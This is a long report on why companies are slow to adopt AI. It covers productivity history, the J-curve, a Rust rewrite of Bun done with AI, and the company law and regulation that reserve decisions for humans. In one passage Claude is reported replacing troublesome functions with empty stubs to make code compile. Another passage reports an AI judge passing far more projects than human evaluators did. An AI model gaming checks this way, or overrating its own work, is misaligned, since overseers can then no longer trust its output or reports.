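Rising wages also contributed to the productivity surge, alongside electricity. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the First World War, and Congress then restricted it by law. After 1920, industrial wages relative to other prices were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers therefore had strong reasons to use labour better just when they could build electric factories cheaply. Conditions like these may take a long time to arrive, and nobody can predict how long from the technology alone.

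### Computers and the organisation of work

The computer followed a similar course. Personal computers spread through offices from the late 1970s, but American productivity growth rose from 1.4% to 2.7% a year only between 1995 and 2005, according to Hazan (2026), in *Does AI Really Boost Productivity?*

The national figures don't show why some companies gained more than others. *Information Technology, Workplace Organization and the Demand for Skilled Labor* (Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 1999) used data on individual American firms. It found that firms with more computers also tended to give ordinary workers broader jobs, centralise decisions less and have more self-managing teams. Firms with more computers, or with more of this kind of organisation, also tended to employ more skilled workers. The published version (2002) added new products and services to the analysis. It found that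 computers, this way of organising work, and new products and services were each worth more in combination with the other two.

Economists call two changes complementary if each is worth more when the other is in place. Let *f*(*t*, *o*) be a company's output, where *t* is 1 if it has the new technology and *o* is 1 if it has the new organisation. The two are complementary if

*f*(1, 1) − *f*(0, 1) > *f*(1, 0) − *f*(0, 0)

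Suppose an insurer settles 100 claims a week (the numbers here are invented). If it adds AI agents but a manager still approves every payment, claims queue for the manager and the total rises only to 103. If it changes the procedure without buying the agents, nobody is free to take the small claims and the total falls to 95. With both changes, it settles 120. The agents add 25 claims a week under the new procedure but only 3 under the old one. An insurer that tried one change at a time would see a gain of 3 and a loss of 5, and might reasonably give up on both.

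The evidence for this from the computer era is good but indirect. Good management might explain why the same companies bought computers, hired skilled staff and reorganised. The kind of organisation that suited computers also might not suit AI. Computers favoured companies that let ordinary workers make more decisions, whereas an insurer might use AI agents to make those decisions instead. But a company will probably still get little from AI if it fits it into its old procedures.

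Hazan cites a 2026 study by Workday, a business-software company, which found that checking and correcting AI output took up 37% to 40% of the time that AI had supposedly saved staff. A company that has not decided which output needs checking will tend to have people check most of it.

### The productivity J-curve

When a company reorganises around a new technology, its measured productivity can fall even while it is building something valuable. Statisticians count complementary investment as a cost, but they mostly don't count the resulting procedures and skills as output. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson include this effect in their model of the productivity J-curve, which Hazan summarises.

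Suppose a company's staff produce 100 units of output a year. If the company diverts a tenth of their effort to redesigning its work, output falls to 90 until the redesign is finished, then rises to 120.

| | Before | During the redesign | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff effort | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Measured output | 100 | 90 | 120 |
| Value of redesign work, which nobody measures | 0 | 10 | 0 |
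| Measured output per unit of effort | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Output per unit of effort, including redesign | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The statistics first understate productivity and then overstate its growth. They show a 10% fall when staff were as productive as before, then a 33% rise from 90 to 120. Even the 20% gain over the original level is partly a return on the earlier redesign, which the accounts never recorded as an investment.

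Whether the project is attractive depends on how long the dip lasts. In a two-year redesign, the company loses 20 units of output, which it recovers in the first year afterwards. In a four-year redesign, it loses 40 and takes two years to recover them. If the redesign fails and output only returns to 100, the company never recovers the loss.

In the J-curve model, a company in the middle of a successful redesign has the same measured output as one that has wasted its money. Weak productivity figures for AI therefore fit both the J-curve and the view that AI isn't much use. Proponents of the J-curve need other evidence that companies are building new procedures and skills.

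Evidence about AI itself is still thin. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study of American manufacturing by Kristina McElheran and co-authors for the idea that AI can lower a firm's productivity before raising it. The 2026 paper covers 510 large companies from 2016 to 2025. It used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to rate the passages about AI in each company's annual filings with the US financial regulator from 1 (no sign of use) to 5 (AI embedded throughout the business).

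Profit margins followed a J-curve from no AI use to deep use. Neither revenue per employee, the study's measure of productivity, nor capital spending had a significant relationship with AI use. Yu and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the pattern in profits. Two-thirds of the companies rated 4 or 5 in 2025 were technology firms, so the result may not hold for an insurer. The profit result modestly supports the J-curve theory, and the lack of a similar curve in productivity counts against it, though revenue per employee is a crude measure.

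The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey thinks the J-curve leaves out the main obstacle, which is institutional problems such as regulation and a decline in business creation. According to Hazan, Frey points out that the productivity surge from computers and the internet lasted barely a decade and was largely confined to the United States. If complementary investment were all that mattered, other rich countries should have had their own surge a few years later. If Frey is right, some countries could go through the dip in productivity and never see much of a rise.

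### Why established companies resist deep change

The J-curve gives managers a sensible reason to hesitate. A head of claims whose bonus depends on this year's output will see that output fall from 100 to 90, and if she expects to change jobs within two years, she can expect her successor to get the credit when it reaches 120. Gary Rivlin's article in Mint describes executives with five-year planning cycles, boards that demand returns, and systems bought three years ago that they are still writing off. An old claims system that still pays claims is hard to justify scrapping, as a working steam engine was in 1905.

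Waiting can also benefit the rest of society. Yu and colleagues summarise an economic model by Acemoglu and Lensman in which gradual adoption is best when a new technology might cause serious damage, because early use reveals the risks before every sector depends on it. A government might therefore want to keep some of the adoption lag.

Reorganising can also take years because it can threaten employees. Rivlin gives the example of an insurer that uses AI to speed up the paperwork for minor car accidents but keeps the same layers of review and approval. The insurer could instead let AI assess the damage from the customer's photographs, approve the claim and pay almost at once, but that would threaten the people whose position depends on reviewing and approving claims. The insurer also needs claims staff to explain how they do their work, but they may believe that they are training their own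 replacements.

A company needs help to reorganise because much of its work is undocumented. Suppose managers at an insurer approve every large payment. The rule looks like a precaution against fraud, but it may also be how a manager notices that twenty leaks came from the same faulty boiler, which allows the insurer to recover its money from the manufacturer. Because nobody wrote this down, an insurer that abolishes the approvals will discover this second use only when it stops recovering the money.

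The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman offered a more general explanation in 1984, which they called structural inertia. Customers, lenders and regulators favour organisations that do the same thing reliably and can account for how they did it. Organisations achieve this with fixed routines and clear lines of authority, which also make them hard to change. A company loses some of its reliability while it reorganises, so its risk of failure rises even if the new structure would eventually be better. An insurer that already pays claims correctly therefore has more to lose from reorganising than a new one does. On this theory, resistance to change is common among established companies because it helped them survive.

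Western manufacturers struggled to catch up with Japanese quality methods because they adopted the techniques without the organisation that supported them. Mukherjee's *There's Always a Time Lag (With a Price Tag)* recounts that Americans invented statistical process control, the use of sampling to catch faults during production, in the 1920s. Japanese companies adopted it after the Second World War and combined it with new ways of controlling production. By the early 1980s, they were beating Western competitors, who didn't see that the methods depended on teams and on giving workers authority.

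The knowledge was American and some sixty years old, so lack of access did not cause the delay. Mukherjee also blames the delay for a rise in American unemployment and bankruptcies. That claim is harder to accept, since high interest rates caused a deep recession in those years.

### Which parts of a reorganisation AI could shorten

AI can help to redesign the company that adopts it, which electric motors could not do for factories. Past adoption times may therefore be a poor guide to how long companies will take with AI. The insurer in the earlier example needed 18 months to change its claims work after AI became able to do it. The table divides those months into steps and gives a guess at how much time AI might save on each. All the figures are invented, and the steps run one after another.

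| Step | Months without AI's help | Months with AI's help |
|---|---|---|
| Find out how staff really handle claims | 2 | 1 |
| Design the new procedure | 1 | 0.5 |
| Get managers and staff to agree | 4 | 4 |
| Rebuild the software and move the data | 6 | 1 |
| Train staff for their new jobs | 2 | 1.5 |
| Run a trial until people trust the results | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 18 | 11 |

The best evidence for a large saving comes from software. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using AI to translate Bun, a tool he created for running and building JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into another, Rust, in 11 days in May 2026. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig code and suffered from memory faults that Rust can largely prevent. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. The AI use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices.

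Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate patterns from one language to the other, then tried the method on three files. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. When a copy wrote code, at least two others checked it for faults without seeing the first copy's reasoning. Sumner still spent most of the 11 days watching for problems and correcting the instructions. Within two minutes of the first full run, the copies were interfering with one another's files. Later, when he asked for code that would compile, Claude replaced some of the troublesome functions with empty ones.

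He could trust the outcome because Bun already had about a million automatic checks, written in a third language, that worked on both the old and new versions. He merged the new code only after it passed every check on all six types of system Bun supports. Even so, the translation introduced 19 known faults, which the team later fixed.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased Anthropic model, so he had an interest in a good result. But part of his account is easy to check. The programmer Willison (2026) inspected his own copy of Claude Code in July and found the Rust version of Bun inside it. He also noted that Bun had so far released that version only as a preview. This was 66 days after Sumner merged the code, six times as long as the translation had taken. Some of that time went on improvements, but Sumner had also written that when he merged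 the code, he was confident enough to commit to the new version though not yet to release it.

Cutting a year to 11 days is a 33-fold speedup. If the insurer achieved the same speedup on its software, the six months in the table would shrink to less than a week. By Amdahl's law, the whole reorganisation would still take about 12 months, because software accounts for only a third of the original time.

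An insurer would probably not do as well. The new version of Bun was supposed to behave like the old one, so the old version showed what was correct in almost every case. Sumner also kept the program's structure, much as the mill in Taftville kept its shafts. An insurer that redesigns its claims work wants the new software to behave differently, and no existing test can check whether the new behaviour is right. Few old claims systems have a million checks, and many contain customer data that the insurer has to move without losing any. The estimate in the table is therefore a month.

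A company that can replace its software in weeks can also try a new procedure, find that it doesn't work and try another. Sumner says that his team would never have done the translation by hand, because it would have had to stop fixing bugs and adding features for a year. The developer Mitchell Hashimoto, whom Willison quotes, observed that projects used to be locked into their programming languages and increasingly aren't. If progress in AI research produces better coding agents, the part of the adoption lag that comes from replacing software should shrink first.

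AI can also help companies find out how work is done and train staff. Hazan describes a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond of 5,172 customer-support agents, who resolved 14% more issues an hour with an AI assistant. Novice and low-skilled agents gained 35%, while the most experienced gained little or nothing. The assistant seemed to pass the best agents' unwritten knowledge on to the others. An insurer might recover some of its adjusters' unwritten rules in the same way if it has records of their conversations and decisions.

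Those support agents kept the same job, but after a redesign the insurer's adjusters would need different skills to handle disputes and audit the AI's decisions. Hazan also reports a field study of 244 management consultants who had identical AI tools. Those who handed whole tasks to the AI developed no new skills. A junior adjuster who never settles a small claim may not learn enough to notice when the AI has settled one badly. The table includes only a modest saving on training because people still need time to practise.

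Agreement is harder to speed up. AI could build a working version of the new procedure in days, so managers could see what they were arguing about. This would help if they disagreed because they misunderstood the plan, but would do little to persuade a manager who objects because it abolishes her department. Communication does seem to matter for staff. Yu and colleagues cite research by Makridis in which workers who clearly understood their company's plan for AI were more likely to use AI often, although using it often may have led them to pay more attention to the plan.

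A shorter project might reduce resistance indirectly. If the insurer diverts a tenth of its effort for 18 months, it gives up 15% of a year's output. Over 11 months, it gives up about 9%, and the head of claims is more likely to still be in her job when the gains arrive. The four months needed to reach agreement could then fall too, but only once managers had seen enough quick reorganisations to expect theirs to be quick.

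How soon a company can trust AI depends partly on how fast results come in. Suppose the insurer wants 95% confidence that AI makes a serious error in fewer than 1% of small claims. It needs a sample of about 300 claims with no serious errors, because when none are found, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of claims. At 100 claims a week, collecting the sample takes three weeks. But a customer who has been wrongly refused may take two months to complain, so the trial lasts nearly three months however fast the AI works. The insurer could test the AI on old claims in an afternoon and expose many faults, but it would not learn how customers would have reacted where the AI's decision differed from the adjuster's.

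## What company law reserves for people

An insurer that has tested its AI and trusts the results still can't put it in charge of the company. Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, allows only human beings to be directors. Germany has a similar rule, and the United Kingdom requires at least one human director. How much these rules slow adoption depends on which decisions the directors must make themselves.

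### Who may direct a company

Section 141(b) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* requires a board of one or more members, "each of whom shall be a natural person". That wording was still in force in August 2026. Under section 141(a), the board manages the company or directs those who do, unless the code or the company's certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. The certificate can give the board's powers to another "person or persons". That could arguably include another company, but not software, which is not a person in law. Section 142, on officers such as the chief executive, doesn't mention natural persons, though its reference to vacancies caused by death would fit an AI system poorly.

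In the United Kingdom, section 155 of the *Companies Act 2006* requires a company to have at least one director who is a natural person. According to the Act's official notes, any other legal person, such as a company, can serve alongside the human director. An AI system cannot, because it has no legal personality. The government can order a company with no human director to appoint one within a set period of one to three months, and ignoring the order is an offence.

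Parliament voted in 2015 to require all directors to be natural persons, with power to make exceptions. By August 2026, that rule was in force only "for specified purposes", and Mondaq's *Directors and ECCTA 2023* notes that the government had not set a date for the wider restrictions. Human directors have had to verify their identity since 18 November 2025, according to Mondaq.

German law is stricter about who may manage. In the official translation at juris, section 76(3) of the Stock Corporation Act allows only a natural person with unrestricted legal capacity to sit on the management board, which runs the company "on its own responsibility". Omnilex's *Aktiengesetz (AktG)*, a copy of the German text as amended in February 2026, has the same rule. *§ 6 Directors* shows that the law on private limited companies has it too.

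The rest of section 76(3) suggests one reason for requiring board members to be people. It bars anyone convicted of certain crimes, such as delaying an insolvency filing, from management boards for five years. Such a ban can end a manager's career, but it would have little effect on an AI system that its developer could replace the next day.

Some scholars think the American rule is too strict. The law professor Stephen Bainbridge argued on Oxford Law Blogs (2017) that it prevents useful experiments. He and Todd Henderson had proposed letting companies hire a specialist firm to serve as their board. Such a firm could do most of its work with AI and still be a legal person that shareholders could sue, so no one would have to decide whether software can be a director.

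### Delegation and the duty to oversee

The human directors of a Delaware company can let officers, employees and software run the business day to day, provided that the board remains in charge. In *Grimes v. Donald* (1996), the Delaware Supreme Court treated an informed decision to delegate as an ordinary business judgment, but held that directors may not give up their duties altogether. A board can also delegate to committees, but only directors may sit on them. A committee cannot change the bylaws or approve a matter that the code requires the company to put to shareholders, such as most mergers.

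Directors are fiduciaries, which Lumen Learning defines as people entrusted with power for someone else's benefit. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company rather than for themselves. Courts normally presume that directors have met both duties. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 141* traces this presumption to section 141(a). A shareholder has to show gross negligence to overcome the presumption on grounds of care.

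A board that delegates a task still has a duty to oversee it. The Delaware Court of Chancery set out this duty in 1996 in the *Caremark* case, after a health-care company had paid about $250 million over alleged illegal payments to doctors. Directors must try in good faith to set up a system for learning whether the company is obeying the law. They breach the duty if they set up no such system, or if they have one and knowingly ignore the information it provides. The court warned that such claims would be extremely hard for shareholders to win.

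*Marchand v. Barnhill* showed in 2019 that these claims can at least survive a motion to dismiss. The ice-cream maker Blue Bell Creameries had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received test results showing contamination, but according to the complaint, the board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for hearing about it. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed because food safety was essential to the company's business and the board had apparently made no effort to monitor it. In 2023, the Court of Chancery held in a case about McDonald's that officers also have a duty of oversight within their own areas.

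Paying claims correctly is as central to an insurer as making safe ice cream was to Blue Bell. If the insurer lets AI settle claims, its board needs regular reports on wrongful refusals, complaints and breaches of insurance law. The AI's own reports on its work may not be enough. In a Center for AI Safety test, an AI judge passed nearly three times as many freelance projects as the human evaluators did. A board that knew of such results and still had nobody check a sample of settled claims by hand would find it harder to argue that it had tried in good faith to monitor them.

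### Whether directors can rely on AI's advice

Section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records or on reports from its officers, employees and committees. It also protects directors who rely in good faith on advice from any other person, if the company chose that person with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the subject is within that person's expertise. An AI model is not a person, so on a literal reading the section does not protect directors who rely on its advice.

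Directors have at least three ways around this. An officer can adopt the AI's analysis and present it as her own report. The company can file the output among its records, although a court might doubt that the section was meant to protect advice merely because the company filed it. Or the directors can claim to rely on the company that supplied the AI, which is a legal person and may well be an expert. But its expertise may be in building models, not in judging whether this insurer should buy a rival.

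The first way is the safest, but *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) shows its limits. The directors of Trans Union had agreed to sell the company after a two-hour meeting. They relied mainly on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive and had not seen the agreement. The Delaware Supreme Court found them grossly negligent and refused them the protection of section 141(e), partly because the chief executive did not know the essential terms of the agreement he was presenting. An officer who reads out an AI's recommendation without understanding it would be in much the same position.

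The financial risk to directors has fallen since then. In 1986, Delaware allowed companies to excuse directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care, and most large companies now do so. The exemption does not cover bad faith, which includes knowingly failing to oversee the business. A director who misunderstands an AI's analysis will therefore rarely have to pay, but one who knowingly stops reading the reports might.

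### Certifying the accounts

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, places duties on individual executives at companies that file financial reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Under section 302, the chief executive and the chief financial officer must each certify every quarterly and annual report. They state that they have reviewed it, that to their knowledge it contains no materially false statement, and that they are responsible for the controls behind the figures and have evaluated them. The Commission's rules do not allow anyone else to sign for them, even with a power of attorney.

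Section 906 makes it a crime to certify a report while knowing that it does not meet the requirements. The maximum penalty is 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or 20 years and $5 million if the violation is wilful. An officer who trusts an AI's figures without knowing they are wrong would not normally commit this crime. But she also certifies that she has reviewed the report and evaluated the controls. If she has done neither, she knows that her statement is false, even if the figures are accurate.

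### A Delaware company that wants AI to run everything

Suppose the insurer is a Delaware corporation listed on a stock exchange, and its board wants AI to make every decision the law allows. The table covers only company and securities law. Insurance, employment and data rules may add other conditions.

| Decision | What the law requires | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|
| Setting premiums | Nothing beyond board oversight, so AI can decide | None |
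| Buying repair services | The same | None |
| Hiring claims staff | The same | None |
| Certifying accounts | Personal signatures of the chief executive and chief financial officer | None |
| Issuing shares | A board vote, after which others can settle the details within limits | None if all directors consent in writing |
| Approving a merger | A board vote and usually a shareholder vote | 20 days' notice of the shareholder meeting |

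For the first three decisions, the board could pass one resolution that lets the AI set premiums within a range, sign contracts up to a certain value and fill posts within a budget. The contracts would bind the insurer. Delaware, like many states, has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which lets two computer programs make a contract even if no person reviewed what they did.

The certificates need two signatures but no waiting period. AI can prepare the report, test the controls and flag unusual entries. The officers then have to read enough to sign honestly. The company can file before the Commission's deadlines.

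Directors must approve the issue of shares, but under section 141(f) they can do so without meeting if they all consent in writing or electronically. A director can also sign a consent in advance, to take effect if a stated event occurs within 60 days. The board can instead set a maximum number of shares, a minimum price and a period, and leave the rest to a "person or body". The Delaware Code's phrase may not cover an AI, so a cautious company would have an officer confirm the AI's choice. The terms of a class of shares can also depend on outside facts, which the code defines to include "a determination or action by any person or body". A formula based on market prices would probably be safer than one based on an AI's opinion.

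The merger is the only item with a waiting period. The directors must approve the agreement and declare it advisable, and holders of a majority of the shares must then usually vote for it at a meeting with at least 20 days' notice. If a few shareholders own a majority, they can often consent in writing instead, without the 20-day wait. In practice, a merger of listed companies takes months because of disclosure documents and competition law, whoever negotiates it.

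A private company could operate with a single human director, who could also hold all the offices. The listed insurer would need more people, since American stock exchanges require most listed companies to have an audit committee of at least three independent directors. It could meet these requirements with a few people and still let AI do almost all the work.

### Companies controlled by software

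Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that software could control a company without any human director or owner. His proposal uses the limited liability company, or LLC, an American form of business whose owners, called members, can arrange its management largely as they like. It has four steps:

1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement, the LLC's internal contract, under which the company does whatever a particular piece of software decides.
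3. She transfers property to the company.
4. She withdraws, leaving an LLC with no members whose agreement still requires it to follow the software.

The software would not be a legal person, but it could in effect own property, make contracts and sue through the LLC. Many state laws dissolve an LLC that has had no members for 90 days. Bayern argued that the operating agreement can override this rule in some states. Where it cannot, he suggested that two LLCs could each become the other's only member.

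Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written on the regulation of AI, objected that Bayern misread the statutes. He argued that legislatures wrote them for businesses with human owners, and that courts would not interpret a technical gap as permission to remove people altogether. Delaware's LLC law also counts against Bayern's reading, because it normally ends a company that has no members unless someone steps in to continue it. The law professor Lynn LoPucki agreed that algorithms could control companies but considered such companies dangerous. Criminals could act through them and leave no one to imprison, and states that compete for incorporation fees would have little reason to forbid them.

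Scherer's objection is strongest against the fourth step, which an ordinary business such as an insurer has no need to take, because its owners want its profits. The first three steps matter more to such a business. A Delaware LLC does not need a board, and its operating agreement can remove most fiduciary duties, though not the duty to perform that agreement in good faith. A human owner could therefore leave nearly all management to AI with less legal risk than a corporation's directors would face. A new company can choose the LLC form from the start, but converting a listed insurer would take a shareholder vote and might conflict with insurance law.

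### AI systems with a seat on the board

Some organisations have announced AI directors anyway. In 2014, the Hong Kong investment firm Deep Knowledge Ventures said that a program called VITAL had joined its board, but in practice VITAL was an observer. In 2024, the Abu Dhabi investment group International Holding Company openly called its system, Aiden Insight, an observer. *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (Ospanov, 2025) describes how Aiden Insight follows discussions and offers analysis and recommendations during meetings. Because both systems are observers, neither arrangement needs an exception to the natural-person rule.

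Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, went further. Its *First in the Region* (2025) announced that it had a "digital independent member of the Board of Directors with voting rights", called SKAI. The system uses a Kazakh language model and has access to the board's decisions since 2008. *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (Marabai, 2025) reported that SKAI would be able to vote on strategic and financial matters.

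The appointment is real. Samruk-Kazyna's annual report, *Board of Directors and its Committees*, dates SKAI's election to 26 September 2025 and records that it took part in six of the seven board meetings in the rest of the year. When the fund gained a new human director in 2026, KASE's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026) reported that the board had "eight people", which is correct only if SKAI is counted. The fund's website still listed SKAI as a member in August 2026.

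SKAI's influence is much less certain. At its first meeting, it reported that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had risen by 75% in a year to 721 billion tenge, according to *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, 2025). The account mentions no vote by SKAI, and a staff member could have read out the same figures. According to the annual report, the board uses AI to process information, analyse data and prepare recommendations. The news agency Fergana asked whether the appointment was simply a publicity stunt.

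SKAI's appointment may also have been unlawful. Ospanov, a lawyer at the Kazakh firm Unicase, points out that the country's law on joint-stock companies allows only natural persons to be directors. The fund replied to an association of minority shareholders that a special law lets its only shareholder, the government, elect the board. Ospanov answers that this law determines who chooses the directors but not who is eligible. The fund has also been inconsistent about SKAI's status. It told the stock exchange that SKAI was an independent director, but Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, part of its sustainability report, counts only four independent directors, all human.

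Voting is also difficult because directors in Kazakhstan may not delegate their duties, yet someone has to upload SKAI's documents and might have to sign its ballot. The fund's board held 16 of its 21 meetings in 2025 by absentee voting, in which members return ballots without gathering. Ospanov warns that a court could treat the human help as delegation, or exclude SKAI when deciding whether enough members had voted. He advises investors to seek written promises that they will be compensated if a court annuls a decision SKAI took part in.

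Only a director or a shareholder could challenge the validity of the fund's decisions. The fund's only shareholder appointed SKAI, so the fund can take a risk that an insurer with thousands of shareholders could not. An insurer could get the same analysis from an AI observer without raising doubts about whether its decisions were valid.

### How much delay company law causes

Some people see company law as a minor obstacle because it reserves few acts for humans, and a person can approve what AI has prepared. The earlier example of the insurer redesigning its claims work supports this view. The redesign took 18 months, mostly spent on software, agreement among managers and a trial, and company law requires no shareholder vote or waiting period for any of these. The board has to set up oversight, but it can do this during the trial.

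Others reply that approval is quick only if the person does not try to understand the decision. Samruk-Kazyna's board considered 79 matters in 2025. If a director needed three hours to understand each one, she would spend 237 hours a year on them. Suppose AI allowed a company to enter new markets and issue new products ten times as often, and the number of matters rose to 790. The director would need 2,370 hours, which is more than a full-time job. She would have to delegate more, slow the company down or approve things she had not understood.

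Delaware law allows delegation of most business decisions. A board can stop approving each new product and instead set limits, monitor the results and step in when something goes wrong. The law still reserves mergers, accounts and some other acts for people, but a typical insurer faces few of these in a year. Fear of liability may cause more delay than liability itself, because a company's lawyers may advise directors to wait until a court has ruled on whether section 141(e) protects them when they rely on AI advice. Nobody has measured how long companies wait for this reason.

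Company law limits how far automation can go more than it delays its start. A Delaware corporation can lawfully automate most of its work to something like AL4 on the scale that Anthropic used, where people only supervise. Its board cannot reach AL5, where no people are involved, because directors must be natural persons. The lag can end without any company reaching AL5, so this rule adds little to it.

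The rule could matter more later, if human directors became the slowest part of a company that AI otherwise ran. Legislatures could then change it, but how quickly they act varies. In February 2024, Laster, a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, ruled that a common kind of shareholder agreement took too much power from the board, because section 141(a) overrides market practice. Companies objected, and by August an amendment allowing such agreements was in force. But the British restriction on corporate directors still had no date for taking full effect eleven years after Parliament passed it.

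## How regulation changes the time adoption takes

Company law lets a board hand most everyday decisions to AI. Other laws are stricter about loans, dismissals, medical treatment and personal data. They can bar a use of AI, require a person to take part, require approval or consultation beforehand, or make someone liable for any harm it causes. A consultation may delay adoption by months, while a right to human review may cause almost no delay but oblige a company to keep some staff indefinitely.

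### Rules that bar a use

The EU's AI Act has banned employers from using AI to recognise their employees' emotions since 2 February 2025, with limited exceptions. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a company that breaks one of the Act's bans can be fined €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. California will have a similar ban from January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

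It will soon be illegal in both places for an insurer to use software that detects impatience in the voices of its call-centre staff, and waiting will not change that. The insurer can still use AI to answer the calls. Bans this narrow barely affect the lag, because a company can reorganise most of its work without the forbidden use. If a legislature banned AI from settling any claims, the lag for that work would last until the legislature repealed the ban.

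### Rules that require a person

A human review requirement is a legal rule that a person must make, check or be able to overturn a decision. The number of people a company needs depends heavily on which of these the rule demands. Suppose, using invented figures, that a German bank receives 1,400 consumer loan applications a week. A loan officer spends an hour on each and works 35 hours a week, so the bank employs 40 officers. It refuses a fifth of the applications, and a tenth of the refused customers object.

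| What a person must do | Reviews a week | Officers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Make every decision | 1,400 | 40 |
| Check every refusal | 280 | 8 |
| Review a refusal if the customer objects | 28 | 1 |

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts the bank roughly in the last row. Article 22 gives people the right not to face a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The bank can still automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the customer, if the customer explicitly consents, or if a law with suitable safeguards allows it. When the bank relies on a contract or consent, it must let the customer give her view, contest the result and ask for a person to intervene.

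A bank cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having a clerk sign whatever the computer recommends. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score.

The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR. One would clarify that a lender can use the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision. Parliament and the member states were still negotiating the changes in summer 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

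From 2 December 2027, the bank will also have to follow the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including those that assess whether a person is creditworthy. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to override its output or stop it, but they don't generally have to approve each decision. But for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires a company using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

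Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 947 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The law forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss someone (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026). An employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision, using the underlying data or other evidence such as personnel files or interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, the employer may not use it. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied on the system.

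This review takes hours rather than months. If an employer used AI to choose 36 people to dismiss, and a manager needed two hours to check each case, ten managers could finish in a day. The penalty is also small, at $500 per violation. But employers may hesitate because the law does not define "primarily relies". Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system, the employer has to prove either that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* predicts that employees will also try to bring claims on behalf of their colleagues under another California statute.

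SB 947 doesn't prevent a company from replacing its staff with AI. The version Newsom vetoed in 2025 would also have covered hiring, promotion and the assignment of work, but SB 947 omits them.

Professional licensing can keep people in the work permanently. Another Californian law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* reports that Newsom also signed a ban on lawyers handing their core work entirely to AI. These rules are closer to the first row of the table, since a professional remains responsible for every case. If AI preparation cuts the time a doctor needs for each case from twenty minutes to five, she can still decide four times as many. Beyond that, a clinic can handle more cases only by finding more doctors.

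Companies would keep much of their human review of AI output even if no law required it. *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reports interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies about AI in software development. Human evaluation was the step they trusted, but it also held back deployment. The company with the most advanced use of agents still had people check whether the agents' output made sense.

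Regulation added to the work. One safety-regulated company required two people to review code. Another had built agents that assessed what could go wrong with a product, but it could not rely on them for safety work, which required documented limits on how the system would behave. The study's sample is small, and the researchers recruited people who already knew a lot about AI, so companies in general may be further behind. The study still suggests that repealing a review requirement would save less time than one would expect from the number of legally required reviews.

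### Rules that require approval or consultation first

German companies have to negotiate some changes with their works council, which employees elect to represent them. Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act requires an employer to get the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair decides. In companies with more than 20 employees, section 111 also requires the employer to consult the council about major changes, such as closing an important department or introducing fundamentally new working methods.

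The council can block the software until the committee has ruled, but it cannot veto the closure. The employer must still seriously try to agree with the council on how and when the closure will happen, or risk paying compensation. The council can also demand a social plan, which sets severance pay and other help for those affected, and the committee can impose one.

American law mostly requires employers to give notice of large layoffs. The federal WARN Act requires employers with at least 100 employees to give 60 days' notice before closing a site or operating unit where at least 50 people will lose their jobs, and before some other mass layoffs. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* explains that California has its own 60-day rule for employers with 75 or more people. From January 2027, California employers who must give this notice must also say if AI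 or other automation is a substantial cause, and name the jobs and the type of technology. The extra disclosure doesn't lengthen the 60 days, but it may make employers who fear bad publicity more cautious.

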